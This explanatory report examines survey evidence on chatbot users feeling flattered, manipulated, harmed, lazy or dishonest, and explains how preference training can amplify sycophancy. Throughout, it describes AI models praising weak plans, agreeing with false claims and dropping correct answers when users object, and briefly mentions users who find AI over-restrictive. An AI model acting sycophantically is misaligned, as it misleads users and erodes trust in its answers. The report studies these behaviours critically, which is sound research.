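# How often chatbot users report being flattered, manipulated, harmed or made to feel lazy or dishonest

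## Chatbots and the feelings users report about them

Many people who use chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude find them useful, but some also say that a chatbot flattered, manipulated or harmed them, or that using it made them feel lazy or dishonest. Imagining the Digital Future (2025), a research centre at Elon University, surveyed 500 American users in January 2025. Of these, 50% said they had felt lazy, 35% that they were cheating and 21% that the model had manipulated them.

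A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Its developer first trains it to predict what comes next in a very large body of writing. A chatbot is the app or web page where a person types messages to the model and reads its answers. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Google makes Gemini and Anthropic makes Claude. Developers often change the model behind a chatbot without renaming the app. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI reported five major updates to one model, GPT-4o, in about a year, all concerned with its personality and helpfulness. Two people who describe "ChatGPT" a year apart may therefore be describing programs that behave quite differently.

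### Who uses chatbots, and for what

In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, 49% said they use chatbots, compared with 33% in the summer of 2024. The earlier survey asked whether people had ever used a chatbot, which would also have counted those who tried one once and stopped, so the real rise is probably at least as large as it looks. In the 2026 survey, 24% of adults said they use a chatbot every day, and 4% said they do so "almost constantly".

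Pew found that 44% of adults use ChatGPT, followed by Gemini (24%), Microsoft's Copilot (17%), Meta AI (14%), Grok (8%), Claude (6%) and Character.ai (3%). This uneven usage limits what a general survey can show about any one product. On these figures, a sample of 500 chatbot users would include about 450 ChatGPT users and only about 60 Claude users.

Most chatbot use is practical. Among adults, 42% use chatbots to search for information and 20% to ask for medical advice, while 38% of employed adults use them for tasks at work. Fewer adults use them for emotional support or advice (10%) or companionship (4%). Half of adults don't use chatbots, so these last two shares are higher among users, at about 20% and 8%.

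Pew also asked whether chatbots help or hurt people in various parts of their lives, and the answers leaned favourable. Thirty per cent of adults said chatbots help their productivity, while 5% said they hurt it. For creativity, 21% said they help and 11% said they hurt. Views on relationships were about even (6% and 7%), and most users saw no effect either way.

Surveys that question only current users miss people who have never used a chatbot and people who stopped because they disliked using one. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in the full report on Pew's survey, found that roughly three-quarters of adults aged 65 and over never use a chatbot. Six in ten non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason, and worries about privacy and accuracy came next.

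Worldwide, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. It had 900 million by late February 2026, according to CTV News. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the number at 1.2 billion, as Rocha (2026) reported in *1,2 mil milhões de pessoas usam o ChatGPT todas as semanas*. If only one in a hundred of those users had a particular feeling, that would still be 12 million people.

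### How ratings shape what a chatbot writes

After its first training, a model can continue a text but is poor at conversation. Developers therefore train it further, partly through preference training, which adjusts the model towards answers that people, or models used in their place, rate more highly.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for its opinion of her plan to sell candles by monthly subscription. The model produces two answers. One is praise for the plan as exciting and well thought out, with some ideas for the packaging. The other is a warning that the plan's figures add up only if no customer ever cancels. A rater prefers the first. Developers collect many such choices and use them to train a second program, called a reward model, to predict how highly people would rate any new answer. The language model then writes more answers, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust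 the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The rater's choice therefore makes the model slightly more likely to praise another user's weak plan.

OpenAI describes its own training in much the same way, but says it uses several reward signals at once. These include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The balance among the signals affects how the finished model behaves.

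What went wrong with Nadia's plan is usually called sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) count only agreement with something false, but note that other researchers include emotional validation and undeserved praise. Flattery is sycophancy in the form of excessive or insincere praise. Excess is the more useful test for a program, because anyone can compare the praise with the plan, while it's unclear what it would mean for a language model to be sincere.

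A slight lean among raters can become a strong lean in the model, and the standard formulas that Shapira and colleagues analyse show how. (RLHF, in their title, is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known kind of preference training.) The reward model gives every answer a score r, fitted so that

chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

If 60% of raters prefer the warm answer to Nadia and 40% the critical one, the warm answer's score is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. In the idealised case, training multiplies the model's original probability of giving each answer by e^(βr), then rescales the results to add up to one. Here r is the answer's score and β is how hard the developer pushes towards high scores. If the model started out giving the two answers equally often, then at β = 1 it gives the warm one 60% of the time, matching the raters' preferences.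 At β = 5, with the same preferences, it gives the warm one 88% of the time.

The same arithmetic can also benefit users, because training makes criticism more common if raters lean towards critical answers. Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models score agreement or correction higher, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's error and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When the researchers selected the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger batches, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others.

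How strongly people themselves prefer agreement is less certain. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an automated grader to score how far each answer in three large collections of human ratings validated the user. People preferred the more validating answer more often than the less validating one, by 10.6 percentage points in a collection where crowdworkers played the part of users, 8.6 points on a public site where real users vote on answers, and only 1.5 points in a collection from annotators in five countries. The gap was often largest where the user was right and agreement was the proper response.

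Those averages mask large differences, however. When users made mistaken claims about morals or their dealings with other people, voters on the public site favoured the more validating answer by 23.4 points, while the annotators in five countries leaned very slightly the other way. So only some people's ratings push models towards flattery, and only on some subjects, but training can enlarge that push.

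Chatbots can become flattering without anyone intending it. Shapira and colleagues suggest that a rater may pick the answer that feels more supportive, or that spares the user embarrassment, without sharing the user's belief. Or the rater may hold the same mistaken belief and think the answer that agrees with it is correct. They conjecture that this second effect is strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, as when a user presses a thumbs-up button. OpenAI made a similar point after withdrawing an update that had made ChatGPT noticeably more flattering, saying that aims such as being supportive "can have unintended side effects".

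Besides ratings, information about the user can increase sycophancy. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a short profile of the user just before the user's message, roughly as a chatbot's memory feature might, inappropriate agreement rose by about seven points.

Approval is also different from engagement, which is how much and how often people use a product, measured for example by how long their sessions last or whether they come back. Nadia might give the warm answer a thumbs-up and then not open the app for a week, or she might spend two hours arguing with an answer that annoyed her. A developer can train a model on approval without wanting people to spend more time with it, and a report of flattery alone isn't enough to tell whether the developer was seeking approval or engagement. Companies track both. OpenAI, for example, wrote that when it tests new models on small groups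 of users, it looks at ratings and patterns of use.

### What the chatbot did, and what users think of themselves

Users who say they felt "flattered" or "manipulated" are describing something the chatbot did. Manipulation here means influence that bypasses a person's judgement instead of informing it, though philosophers disagree about whether it requires intent. Users who say "lazy" or "cheating" are judging themselves. "Harmed" describes an outcome without specifying who or what caused it.

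One conversation can lead to all five. Suppose Nadia's candle plan is also her coursework for a business class. She shows it to a chatbot and is flattered to read that she has a rare instinct for what customers want. She mentions that she may wait a year before investing her savings, and reads that founders who hesitate usually regret it. Later she calls this answer manipulative because she thinks it played on her fear and gave her no reasons. She had meant to do the financial forecast herself, but it's late, so she has the chatbot write it and feels lazy. She submits the forecast under her own name, against the course rules, and feels dishonest. Then she is harmed when she orders stock based on the forecast, sells only a third of it and loses £2,000.

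Each feeling can occur alone. Nadia could enjoy a chatbot's flattery but discount it and do all the work herself. The chatbot could manipulate her by playing on her fears without praising her. She could feel lazy for having it plan her meals for the week, even though this breaks no rule and harms nobody. If she used a chatbot in a course that bans them but worked until midnight checking and rewriting every line, she could feel dishonest without feeling lazy. And a chatbot could give her the wrong tax deadline and cause her to be fined, without flattering or pressuring her.

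These differences affect what a report can prove. If Nadia says the chatbot flattered her, someone else can read the conversation and judge whether the praise was excessive. The conversation is also evidence for a claim of manipulation, but that claim is harder to settle from the text. No transcript can show whether she was lazy, because that depends on how much work she thinks she should have done. Classrooms have rules against cheating, but offices often do not, and there the feeling of having cheated may come from what she imagines her colleagues would think. If she reports harm, the loss may be easy to document, but it is harder to show that the chatbot caused it, because she might have ordered the candles anyway.

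What a developer could do also depends on the feeling. If OpenAI or Google trained its model to praise users less, reports of flattery should fall. Reports of laziness might not change, and could well rise if the new model were better at writing financial forecasts. A high rate of guilt among users is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot treats them badly. In the January 2025 survey, feeling lazy and feeling dishonest were each more common than feeling manipulated, so a total of all the unpleasant feelings would mostly count users' opinions of their own conduct.

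### Where the evidence comes from

Nearly everything known about these feelings comes from self-report, meaning people's own accounts of their experiences. Surveys can show how common a feeling is if the respondents resemble the population and understand the questions as intended. Open interviews, in which people answer at length in their own words, show what someone means by "manipulated" or "lazy" and whether the subject comes up without prompting, but they involve too few people to yield a rate. Complaints to regulators and online posts can document serious cases in detail, but they can't show how frequent such cases are because contented users seldom write in. Experiments that randomly assign people to a more or a less flattering chatbot can show whether the chatbot's behaviour causes the feeling, at least over the short time that most experiments last.

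## The 2025 survey that asked users about all of these feelings

From 21 to 23 January 2025, Elon University surveyed the same 500 people about flattery, manipulation, harm, laziness and cheating in a single question. *Close encounters of the AI kind* (Rainie, 2025) describes them as a probability sample of American adults who use large language models (LLMs), and says it may be the first of its kind. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of being selected.

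The polling firm SSRS supplied the respondents from its standing panel. It recruits panel members mainly by picking addresses at random from the US Postal Service's delivery file, which covers 98–99% of the population, and adds others by dialling random prepaid mobile numbers (SSRS, 2025). Unlike most online panels, it doesn't accept volunteers. Volunteers join through a panel company's website, generally in response to an offer of money, according to AAPOR (2022), the American pollsters' association. They probably spend more time online than other people, which matters a good deal in a survey about chatbots.

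Even when pollsters select people at random, most of those selected never answer. In a study that used three probability panels, Pew Research Center reported response rates of 1.4%, 3% and 7%, after accounting for everyone who refused to join, dropped out or skipped the survey. Weighting can correct the balance of ages or education levels among those who remain, but it can't correct for a trait that nobody measured, such as a readiness to complain about technology.

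SSRS first asked 939 panel members whether they ever use LLMs, and 52% said yes. Of the 500 users who took the full survey, 34% used an LLM at least once a day and 48% used one less often than several times a week.

### Ten experiences and how often users had them

Question 22 read: "Have you ever experienced these things when you used LLMs?" SSRS asked 261 of the users about five items and the other 239 about five different ones, in random order. The group of 239 got the items on flattery, manipulation, cheating, laziness and damage to health. The table gives the answers in percent, with some items shortened.

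| Experience | People asked | Any yes | Yes, a lot of times | Yes, sometimes | Yes, but not very often | No | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt lazy or that they were taking a too-easy shortcut | 239 | 50 | 9 | 17 | 24 | 43 | 7 |
| Felt like they were cheating | 239 | 35 | 5 | 12 | 18 | 57 | 8 |
| Felt frustrated or confused | 261 | 35 | 6 | 11 | 18 | 55 | 11 |
| Felt they were becoming too dependent on the LLM for answers | 261 | 33 | 4 | 12 | 17 | 63 | 4 |
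| Felt like they were being flattered | 239 | 23 | 4 | 8 | 11 | 67 | 10 |
| Made a significant mistake or bad decision by relying on wrong information | 261 | 23 | 3 | 8 | 13 | 68 | 9 |
| Felt manipulated by the LLM | 239 | 21 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 70 | 9 |
| Compromised their privacy | 261 | 21 | 5 | 9 | 7 | 55 | 24 |
| Hurt their emotional or physical health | 239 | 17 | 2 | 6 | 9 | 75 | 8 |
| Embarrassed themselves in a shameful way | 261 | 14 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 80 | 6 |

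Rainie's headline figures are the "any yes" totals, which include people who answered "yes, but not very often". If those answers are not counted, about 11% had felt manipulated, 12% flattered, 26% lazy and 17% that they were cheating. The share reporting harm to health falls from 17% to 8%. So about half of each total comes from people who rarely had the experience. Someone who felt manipulated once in two years of using chatbots counts towards the 21% just as much as someone who feels it every day.

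Rainie's text misstates one result. It puts the share who had made a significant mistake "a lot of the time or sometimes" at 23%, and adds that others had done so "but not very often". In the table, the 23% already includes those others, and about 11% had made such a mistake at least sometimes. The web version (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2025) contains the same error.

Flattery is also easy to miss in the published results. The official summary, the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The increasingly human-like way people are engaging with language models* (2025), lists seven "darker impacts", including manipulation and loss of privacy, at 21% each. The list omits flattery, at 23%, as well as harm to health and embarrassment. The three omitted figures appear in a chart in the full report.

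Even so, 76% of users were satisfied with the overall performance of the LLMs they used, and 15% were dissatisfied. 54% thought LLMs had improved their productivity, and 4% that LLMs had worsened it. Users were more divided on the models' "care in following human ethics", with 47% satisfied, 25% dissatisfied and 28% unsure.

Many of the users who had complaints must also have been satisfied. Since 76% and 50% add up to more than 100%, at least a quarter of users had felt lazy at some point and were satisfied anyway, assuming that the 239 people who answered about laziness resembled the whole sample. This isn't surprising, because a chatbot that does a task well gives its user more opportunity to feel lazy. It is harder to say how many of those who felt manipulated were satisfied. More users felt manipulated (21%) than were dissatisfied (15%), so some of those who felt manipulated were probably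 satisfied or undecided.

### How precise the percentages are

Answers from 239 people can't fix a percentage very exactly. Pollsters express this as a margin of error, usually at the 95% level. As Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* explains, if a pollster ran the same survey 100 times, about 95 of the results should fall within the margin of the true value. The formula is

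margin = 1.96 × √(d × p × (1 − p) / n),

where p is the percentage written as a fraction, n is the number of people who answered, and d is the design effect, which allows for the precision that weighting costs. Rainie gives d as 1.40 for the group of 239, so their answers are worth about as much as those of 171 people in a simple random sample. For "felt manipulated", the margin is

1.96 × √(1.40 × 0.21 × 0.79 / 239) ≈ 0.061,

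or about 6 points either way. The true share could easily be anywhere from 15% to 27%. The margin of 5.1 points that Rainie quotes for the survey as a whole applies only to questions that all 500 people answered, such as the one on satisfaction.

The survey therefore can't show whether feeling manipulated or feeling flattered is more common. The two figures, 21% and 23%, differ by about five people out of 239. If the two feelings were unrelated, the margin of error for the difference would be about 9 points, which is larger than the margin for either figure alone because both may be off. The margin would be smaller if the feelings go together, but even if everyone who felt manipulated also felt flattered, it would be about 2 points, as large as the difference itself.

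The larger gaps are more reliable. Laziness is 15 points ahead of cheating, and cheating is 14 points ahead of manipulation. Both gaps exceed their margins of error, which are about 14 and 11 points even on the least favourable assumption about how the answers overlap. Sampling error is therefore a poor explanation for why more users criticised their own conduct than accused the chatbot of manipulating them.

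Figures for the less popular chatbots would be much less precise. Only 9% of the users had used Claude, or about 20 of those who answered about manipulation, so the margin of error would be about 20 percentage points.

Since 52% of American adults used LLMs, the 21% of users who had felt manipulated make up about 11% of all adults (0.52 × 0.21). About 6% of adults had felt manipulated at least sometimes. The half of users who had felt lazy make up about 26% of adults.

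These margins cover only the chance involved in who was sampled. They leave out errors from badly worded questions or from people who refuse to take part, which can be just as large. Gigafact's *Do most election polls have a higher margin of error* cites a 2016 study of 4,221 late-campaign polls that found a real margin of 6 to 7 points, about twice the 3 points that pollsters usually state. Researchers could work that out by comparing the polls with election results, but there is no equivalent count of people who have felt manipulated by a chatbot.

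### Undefined words and a long time span

"Have you ever" questions cover a user's whole history with chatbots. People who have used chatbots every day for two years have had far more chances to feel flattered than people who tried one twice, but the survey asked all of them the same question. The share answering "yes" can also rise over time without any change in the chatbots, because the truthful answer for someone who has once felt manipulated will always be "yes".

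A long time span may also change which experiences people count. Winkielman, Knäuper and Schwarz (1998), in *Looking Back at Anger*, asked American students how often they had been angry. Students asked first about the past week reported an average of about 4 times, equivalent to 216 times a year. Those asked first about the past year averaged only 91. The researchers argue that people take a question about a whole year to be about serious anger, since nobody could expect them to remember every minor irritation. In another experiment, students who had answered about a typical year gave more severe examples of anger than those who had answered about a typical week. The difference disappeared when the question came with a definition of anger that included minor irritations.

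Question 22 covered any time in the past and did not define its terms. Some respondents may have disregarded routine compliments at the start of answers and tried to remember something more striking. If so, 23% understates how many had ever noticed a chatbot flattering them.

Words for frequency also stand for different numbers depending on what they describe. Winkielman and colleagues cite older research in which people took "frequent" to mean a higher number for shootings in Hollywood Westerns than for earthquakes in California. Similarly, a user might say they felt manipulated "a lot of times" after only three or four occasions, but say the same about feeling lazy only if it happened every week.

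People can interpret even concrete words differently. *When Do Misunderstandings Matter?* describes 131 survey interviews about tobacco, after which the researchers asked the same questions again with standard definitions. 12% of people changed their answer about whether they had smoked 100 cigarettes in their lives. "Manipulated" leaves much more room for interpretation than "smoked". One user may think of a slanted answer about politics and another of a chatbot that kept asking follow-up questions. "Flattered" is also ambiguous, because people often say they are flattered when they are simply pleased, and nothing in the item suggests that the praise was excessive.

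Some items also combine two ideas, which Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* advises against because the answers are hard to interpret. The item on laziness was "Felt like you were being lazy or taking a too-easy shortcut". Someone who took a shortcut without feeling lazy could say yes, so the 50% is partly a count of shortcuts. Likewise, "emotional or physical health" covers both an upsetting conversation and bad medical advice.

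Embarrassment can instead lead people to underreport. Pew notes that people understate drug use and tax evasion in surveys, and some users may have been equally reluctant to admit to cheating. The Elon survey should have reduced this problem because all but two of the 500 respondents answered online, and Pew reports that people tend to be more candid without an interviewer. Respondents could also choose the mild answer "yes, but not very often", which makes an admission easier, though it means the results also include people who only faintly remember the feeling.

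Nine percent of respondents answered "don't know" about manipulation, and 10% did about flattery. If everyone in that 9% had felt manipulated, the total would be 30% instead of 21%. Leaving them out makes it 23%. On privacy, more people were unsure (24%) than said yes (21%), perhaps because users seldom learn what happens to the information they type in. Similarly, a person whom a chatbot had successfully manipulated might sincerely answer "no".

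### Why other formats give other percentages

Question 22 required a separate answer for each item. Many surveys instead have people select everything that applies from a single list, as Elon's May 2026 survey did (Rainie and Husser, 2026, *The Rise of AI Companions*). An unticked box in such a list may mean "no", or that the person was unsure or only skimmed the list.

Lau and Kennedy (2019), in *When Online Survey Respondents Only Select Some That Apply*, measured how much the question format affects answers. They randomly assigned 4,581 American adults to yes/no questions or to lists, and asked about twelve bad experiences, such as bankruptcy or being refused health insurance coverage. A larger share reported each experience when asked yes/no questions, by an average of 8 percentage points. The largest gap was for being overcharged by a mechanic or home repairman, which 52% reported with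 yes/no questions and 36% with a list.

Lau and Kennedy believe the yes/no figures are closer to the truth, because people are more likely to keep quiet about an addiction or a bankruptcy than to invent one. YouGov reached a similar view after asking Americans which of twelve drinks they had ever tried, including water, which everyone has drunk. When water had its own question, 99% said yes, but only 93% ticked it in a list. Among adults under 30, 16% left it unticked.

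It is less clear that yes/no questions are more accurate about feelings, because they risk acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever a question puts forward. Few people would agree by mistake that they had gone bankrupt, but a user who had never wondered whether a chatbot was manipulating her might well settle for "yes, but not very often". In an earlier Pew experiment that Lau and Kennedy describe, 78% of people said that "honor and duty are my core values" described them well when it was a separate question, and 44% when it was in a list. They note that answers about vague attitudes seem to change more with the format than answers about concrete events do. Feeling manipulated is surely closer to a vague attitude than to a concrete event, so a list could have produced a figure well below 21%.

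Layout may matter as well as question type. Smyth, Christian and Dillman (2008), in *Does "Yes or No" on the Telephone Mean the Same …*, also report that people endorse significantly more items when they must answer each one. However, *Comparison of Select-All-That-Apply Items with Yes/No Forced Choice Items* reports no difference when both formats appeared as grids, with all the items shown together. In those studies, the higher figures came from yes/no questions asked one at a time.

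List order can affect the results too. In the experiment on personal traits, people given a list chose the first trait about 14 points more often than the last, but the first trait had no such advantage when each trait had its own question. SSRS shuffled the items in question 22 so that no feeling would benefit from always being first.

Open interviews, such as those Anthropic has held with users, usually give lower figures again, because a feeling counts only if the person thinks to mention it. After the 2008 presidential election, Pew Research Center asked voters which issue had mattered most to them. When the economy was one of five options, 58% chose it. When voters answered in their own words, 35% named it, and 43% gave an answer that wasn't among the five options. Pew also notes that more people skip open questions. So 5% of interviewees could mention manipulation unprompted even if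 21% would say yes to a direct question. The lower figure would better indicate how many people are already thinking about manipulation, and the higher one how many recognise the feeling when someone names it.

### Comparing one survey with another

The percentages in these surveys describe different groups. The 21% who had felt manipulated are a share of LLM users. Rainie and Husser's percentages are shares of people who use AI for emotional or social purposes, about 27% of the adults they screened. Polls by employers or software vendors often cover only people at work. This means 35% of a narrow group can be fewer people than 21% of all LLM users.

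The frequency threshold matters as much. If a survey counts only people who "often" feel manipulated, the fair comparison is with the 4% in the Elon table who felt it "a lot of times", or perhaps the 11% who felt it at least sometimes. Using the 21% would make it seem that the Elon respondents felt manipulated far more often than they did.

Differences in format can account for several more points. YouGov's experiments on personal experiences found a typical gap of 4 points between yes/no questions and lists, and Lau and Kennedy found 8. A gap of that size between two surveys in different formats is therefore weak evidence that their respondents had different experiences. Rankings are more dependable than percentages. Lau and Kennedy found that the most and least common experiences were nearly the same in both formats, although the statement about honour and duty dropped from second place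 to fourth. The order of the answers in the Elon survey, with laziness well ahead of manipulation, is therefore probably more informative than the exact percentages.

Trends need the most care, and Pew advises keeping the wording identical and asking the question at a similar point in the questionnaire. A political scientist writing for Good Authority set out to compare attitudes to immigration in 2016 and 2020, but noticed that the survey he was using had changed its question format in between. Elon's surveys of 2025 and 2026 differ in their panels, populations and questions, so they can't show whether complaints about chatbots rose or fell.

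Repeating question 22 exactly would give only limited evidence of change. With another group of 239 people, the share who had felt manipulated would have to rise from 21% to about 31% before chance became an unlikely explanation. Even then, some of the increase could come from the word "ever" in the question, since users would have had more time to feel manipulated at least once.

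## Reports of flattery and too much agreement

In the January 2025 survey, 23% of users said they had felt flattered, but nobody asked them what the chatbot had written. It might have praised their work, agreed with their opinions or sympathised with their feelings, each of which can be right for a different reason.

### Praise, agreement and validation

Suppose Nadia receives the wrong wax from her supplier, drafts an angry email and shows it to a chatbot. Calling the email beautifully written would be praise. Saying that the supplier owes her a refund would be agreement. Saying that anyone would be annoyed to receive the wrong wax would be emotional validation, which means treating a feeling as understandable.

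Praise is appropriate in proportion to how good the email is. Agreement is appropriate if the supplier made the mistake. If the order form shows that Nadia ticked the wrong box, the chatbot should tell her so before she sends anything. Validating her annoyance needs less justification, because it made sense given what she believed when she opened the package. But validation can easily become agreement. "You're right to be angry with them" sounds like sympathy, but it also blames the supplier.

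A chatbot may drop its praise to agree with the user. Illingworth (2026), in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*, describes asking an AI tool for feedback on a poem and getting praise. When he replies that the poem is trash, the tool agrees. Someone who counted only compliments would miss this agreement and score the second answer as an improvement.

### Companion users who say AI agrees too much

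Rainie and Husser asked about agreement directly in a May 2026 survey of people Elon University calls AI companion users. The term is broad, covering anyone who had used AI for at least one of seven social, emotional or personal purposes in the past six months. The most common purpose was entertainment (66%). Only 20% had turned to AI when lonely, and 9% had used it for romantic chat.

The polling firm YouGov interviewed 4,268 adult internet users from its panel of volunteers. It selected 4,031 of them to match the American population in gender, age, race and education, and 1,000 of these were companion users. YouGov also weighted the answers, partly by how people had voted in 2024. The stated margin of error is 3.7 points, but it is valid only if the matching and weighting made the volunteers resemble the rest of the population.

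Question 43 began "Does AI ever seem to..." and let people select every answer that applied. The table shows the main answers in percent. The last row comes from a separate question and combines people who agreed strongly or somewhat.

| Answer | All | Aged 18–44 | Aged 45+ | Light users | Moderate users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree with you too much | 35 | 40 | 23 | 23 | 34 | 39 |
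| Want to keep you talking with it | 27 | 31 | 21 | 20 | 29 | 27 |
| Be more reliable or supportive than your friends or family | 20 | 23 | 14 | 9 | 18 | 25 |
| None of the listed items | 38 | 31 | 52 | 48 | 39 | 34 |
| AI validates my feelings | 55 | 65 | 36 | 30 | 50 | 72 |

The words "too much" make this a better question about sycophancy than the one on feeling flattered, because people who thought the agreement was deserved had no reason to tick it. As in 2025, though, people could tick it after a single occasion. The 62% who ticked something may not all have been complaining, since saying a chatbot is more supportive than friends or family is at least partly a compliment.

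The 17-point age gap is too large to put down to chance, as its margin of error is about 7 points. Heavier use by younger people explains little of it. Among companion users, 41% of those under 45 use a chatbot daily, compared with 26% of older ones, but heavy users were only 5 points more likely than moderate users to say that AI agrees too much. The topics people discuss may matter more, because someone who asks mostly practical questions expresses few opinions for a chatbot to agree with. Among those aged 45 and over, 52% said they don't discuss their mental health with AI, compared with 13% of younger users.

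The figure for light users is much less certain. The survey's totals add up only if this group is the 8% who use a chatbot a few times a year. That is about 80 people, so the true figure could be 11 points higher or lower. Heavy users probably notice excessive agreement more often, but the size of the difference is very uncertain.

Heavy users were also more likely to agree that AI gives them good advice (85%, compared with 71% of the whole sample). Since 39% of heavy users said that AI agrees with them too much, at least 24% of heavy users must hold both views. Some may have learned to discount the agreement, and others may think the advice is good partly because it agrees with them. The survey can't separate these groups.

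Reports of validation are even harder to classify as praise or blame. Rainie and Husser report that one respondent called AI dangerous because it validates almost every feeling or idea. Another described writing to ChatGPT after arguments with a boyfriend about intimacy, and said with apparent approval that it validates "my feelings with reasoning". Both would presumably count towards the 55%.

### Why 23% and 35% are not a trend

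Elon asked about different things in its two surveys, so the results, 23% in January 2025 and 35% in May 2026, don't show that complaints of flattery rose. A chatbot can agree too much without flattering anyone, as when it answers "yes, that's correct" to every mistaken claim, or flatter without agreeing, as when it calls a question brilliant before correcting the person who asked it.

The people surveyed also differed, because companion users tend to use chatbots more than other users. When YouGov screened its panel, 66% of daily users qualified as companion users, compared with 30% of those who use a chatbot a few times a year. This difference probably raised the later figure, while the select-all format probably lowered it. Nobody knows the size of either effect, so subtracting 23 from 35 gives no useful number.

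The percentage appears to fall rather than rise if it is calculated as a share of the population instead of users. The 2025 result amounts to about 12% of American adults (0.52 × 0.23), and the 2026 result to about 9% of adult internet users (0.27 × 0.35). Like the rise, this fall doesn't show a real change, because the 2026 survey didn't ask the question of people who use chatbots only for work or information.

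### A Chinese poll with a much higher figure

In a Chinese survey of 1,334 people, 74.8% said AI had "coaxed" them into feeling good, 27.1% often and 47.7% occasionally. The newspaper China Youth Daily and the survey site Wenjuan ran the survey, which 王 (2026) reported in *超七成受访者曾被AI“哄”得很舒服* (roughly, "Over seven in ten respondents have been 'coaxed' by AI into feeling good").

The verb in the question, 哄 (hǒng), can describe a parent soothing a crying child or a man placating his annoyed girlfriend. It suggests something pleasant but not quite honest. Respondents could say yes gratefully, so the 74.8% doesn't measure complaints and is hardly comparable to Elon's 35%. The respondents were also fairly young, with 93% born in 1980 or later, and the article doesn't explain how the pollsters found them, so the percentages aren't a reliable guide to Chinese users in general.

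The poll is more useful for its details, because it separated kinds of behaviour that the American surveys combine:

| What respondents had experienced | Percent |
|---|---|
| AI praised their view as "completely right" or "insightful" | 50.6 |
| AI admitted error and changed its answer as soon as they questioned it | 45.7 |
| AI praised their work or idea lavishly and avoided criticism | 37.0 |
| AI only comforted them when they were in a bad mood | 35.4 |
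| AI praised their question as deep or well put | 34.8 |
| AI went along with something obviously wrong that they had said | 24.9 |

Not all of these are faults. Some of the views that AI called completely right were no doubt right, and an AI that changes its answer when questioned may have been wrong the first time. The 24.9% is the clearest evidence of sycophancy in the list, because these respondents recognised that what they had said was wrong. It excludes people who were wrong and didn't realise it, whom agreement is most likely to mislead.

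Tests support the reports that AI backs down. Illingworth describes research by UNESCO and University College London in which researchers objected to correct answers that 15 models had given to questions about climate. All 15 models gave up a significant share of their correct answers, mostly at the first objection. So if a chatbot changes its answer after a user objects, the user can't take that as a sign that the objection was sound.

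王 also reports that 73.4% of respondents think sycophantic AI weakens people's ability to empathise, negotiate and argue things through, but this includes 48.6% who thought it possible but without much effect. Only 24.8% were sure of it. About half of respondents (50.2%) expected distorted feedback to deprive people of useful advice, and 32.0% mentioned the benefit that an upset person can find comfort quickly.

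### What Claude users brought up in interviews

Far fewer people mention flattery when nobody suggests it to them. Over one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to an interview about their hopes and fears for AI. In all, 80,508 people from 159 countries took part, in 70 languages.

A version of Claude conducted the interviews. According to Anthropic, its researchers first define a study's questions and goals, and Claude then drafts an interview guide. In the December interviews, Claude asked everyone the same set of questions and chose follow-up questions based on their answers. Classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), also running on Claude, then labeled the transcripts. An interview could receive several labels for the concerns it raised, and the average was 2.3.

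The classifiers found a concern about sycophancy in 10.8% of interviews, or about 8,700. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* defines sycophancy as AI being too agreeable or permissive and encouraging delusions when it should push back. It ranked twelfth of the thirteen main concerns, well behind unreliability (26.7%) and jobs and the economy (22.3%). Slightly more people (11.7%) thought AI was too restricted, for example because it refused legitimate requests.

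The 10.8% figure counts people who were worried, many of whom may never have felt flattered. The interviewer asked whether AI could develop in ways "contrary to your vision or what you value", which prompts people to think about the future and about AI in general. Someone who receives excessive compliments every day might have mentioned unemployment instead. Anthropic separated experience from expectation for some concerns, such as declining thinking skills, but not for sycophancy. Some interviewees clearly had personal experience, though. One American said that Claude had reinforced an inaccurate view of their family's problems and should have been more critical.

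Dataconomy's *Anthropic launches Interviewer bot to quiz users on AI usage* (2025) reports that the invitation appeared as a pop-up window inside Claude. The results leave out people who closed it and people who had already quit Claude because they couldn't stand its tone. Anthropic acknowledges that its interviewees were active users who found Claude useful enough to keep using, and that the interviewer asked about hopes before concerns. A random sample of 80,508 would have a margin of error of about 0.2 points, but a large sample doesn't reduce bias in who accepts the invitation.

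Anthropic, which makes Claude, also had an interest in the answers, and it designed, conducted and analysed the interviews. People who knew their words would go to the company may have softened their criticism out of politeness, or sharpened it in the hope of getting the problem fixed. Using Claude as both interviewer and classifier adds another risk. If Claude tends to overlook complaints about excessive agreement, it will have missed them across thousands of transcripts.

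### How often conversations are actually sycophantic

Anthropic has also looked for the behaviour in real conversations, so its figures don't depend on users noticing it. It sampled 1 million Claude conversations from March and April 2026, kept about 639,000 from different users, and picked out those in which people wanted personal guidance. It then used a classifier to assess whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly.

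According to results quoted by Willison (2026), 9% of the guidance conversations contained sycophantic behaviour. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. In both areas, the user is often the chatbot's only source of information, and there may be no fact to check.

The 9% is a share of conversations and the 10.8% from the interviews is a share of people, so their closeness is a coincidence. The difference matters for any survey that asks whether something has "ever" happened. If every guidance conversation independently had a 9% chance of being sycophantic, 61% of users would have had at least one after ten conversations (1 − 0.91¹⁰ ≈ 0.61). The true share would differ because the chances vary with the subject and the person, but a low rate per conversation is compatible with 35% or more of users having seen the behaviour at some point.

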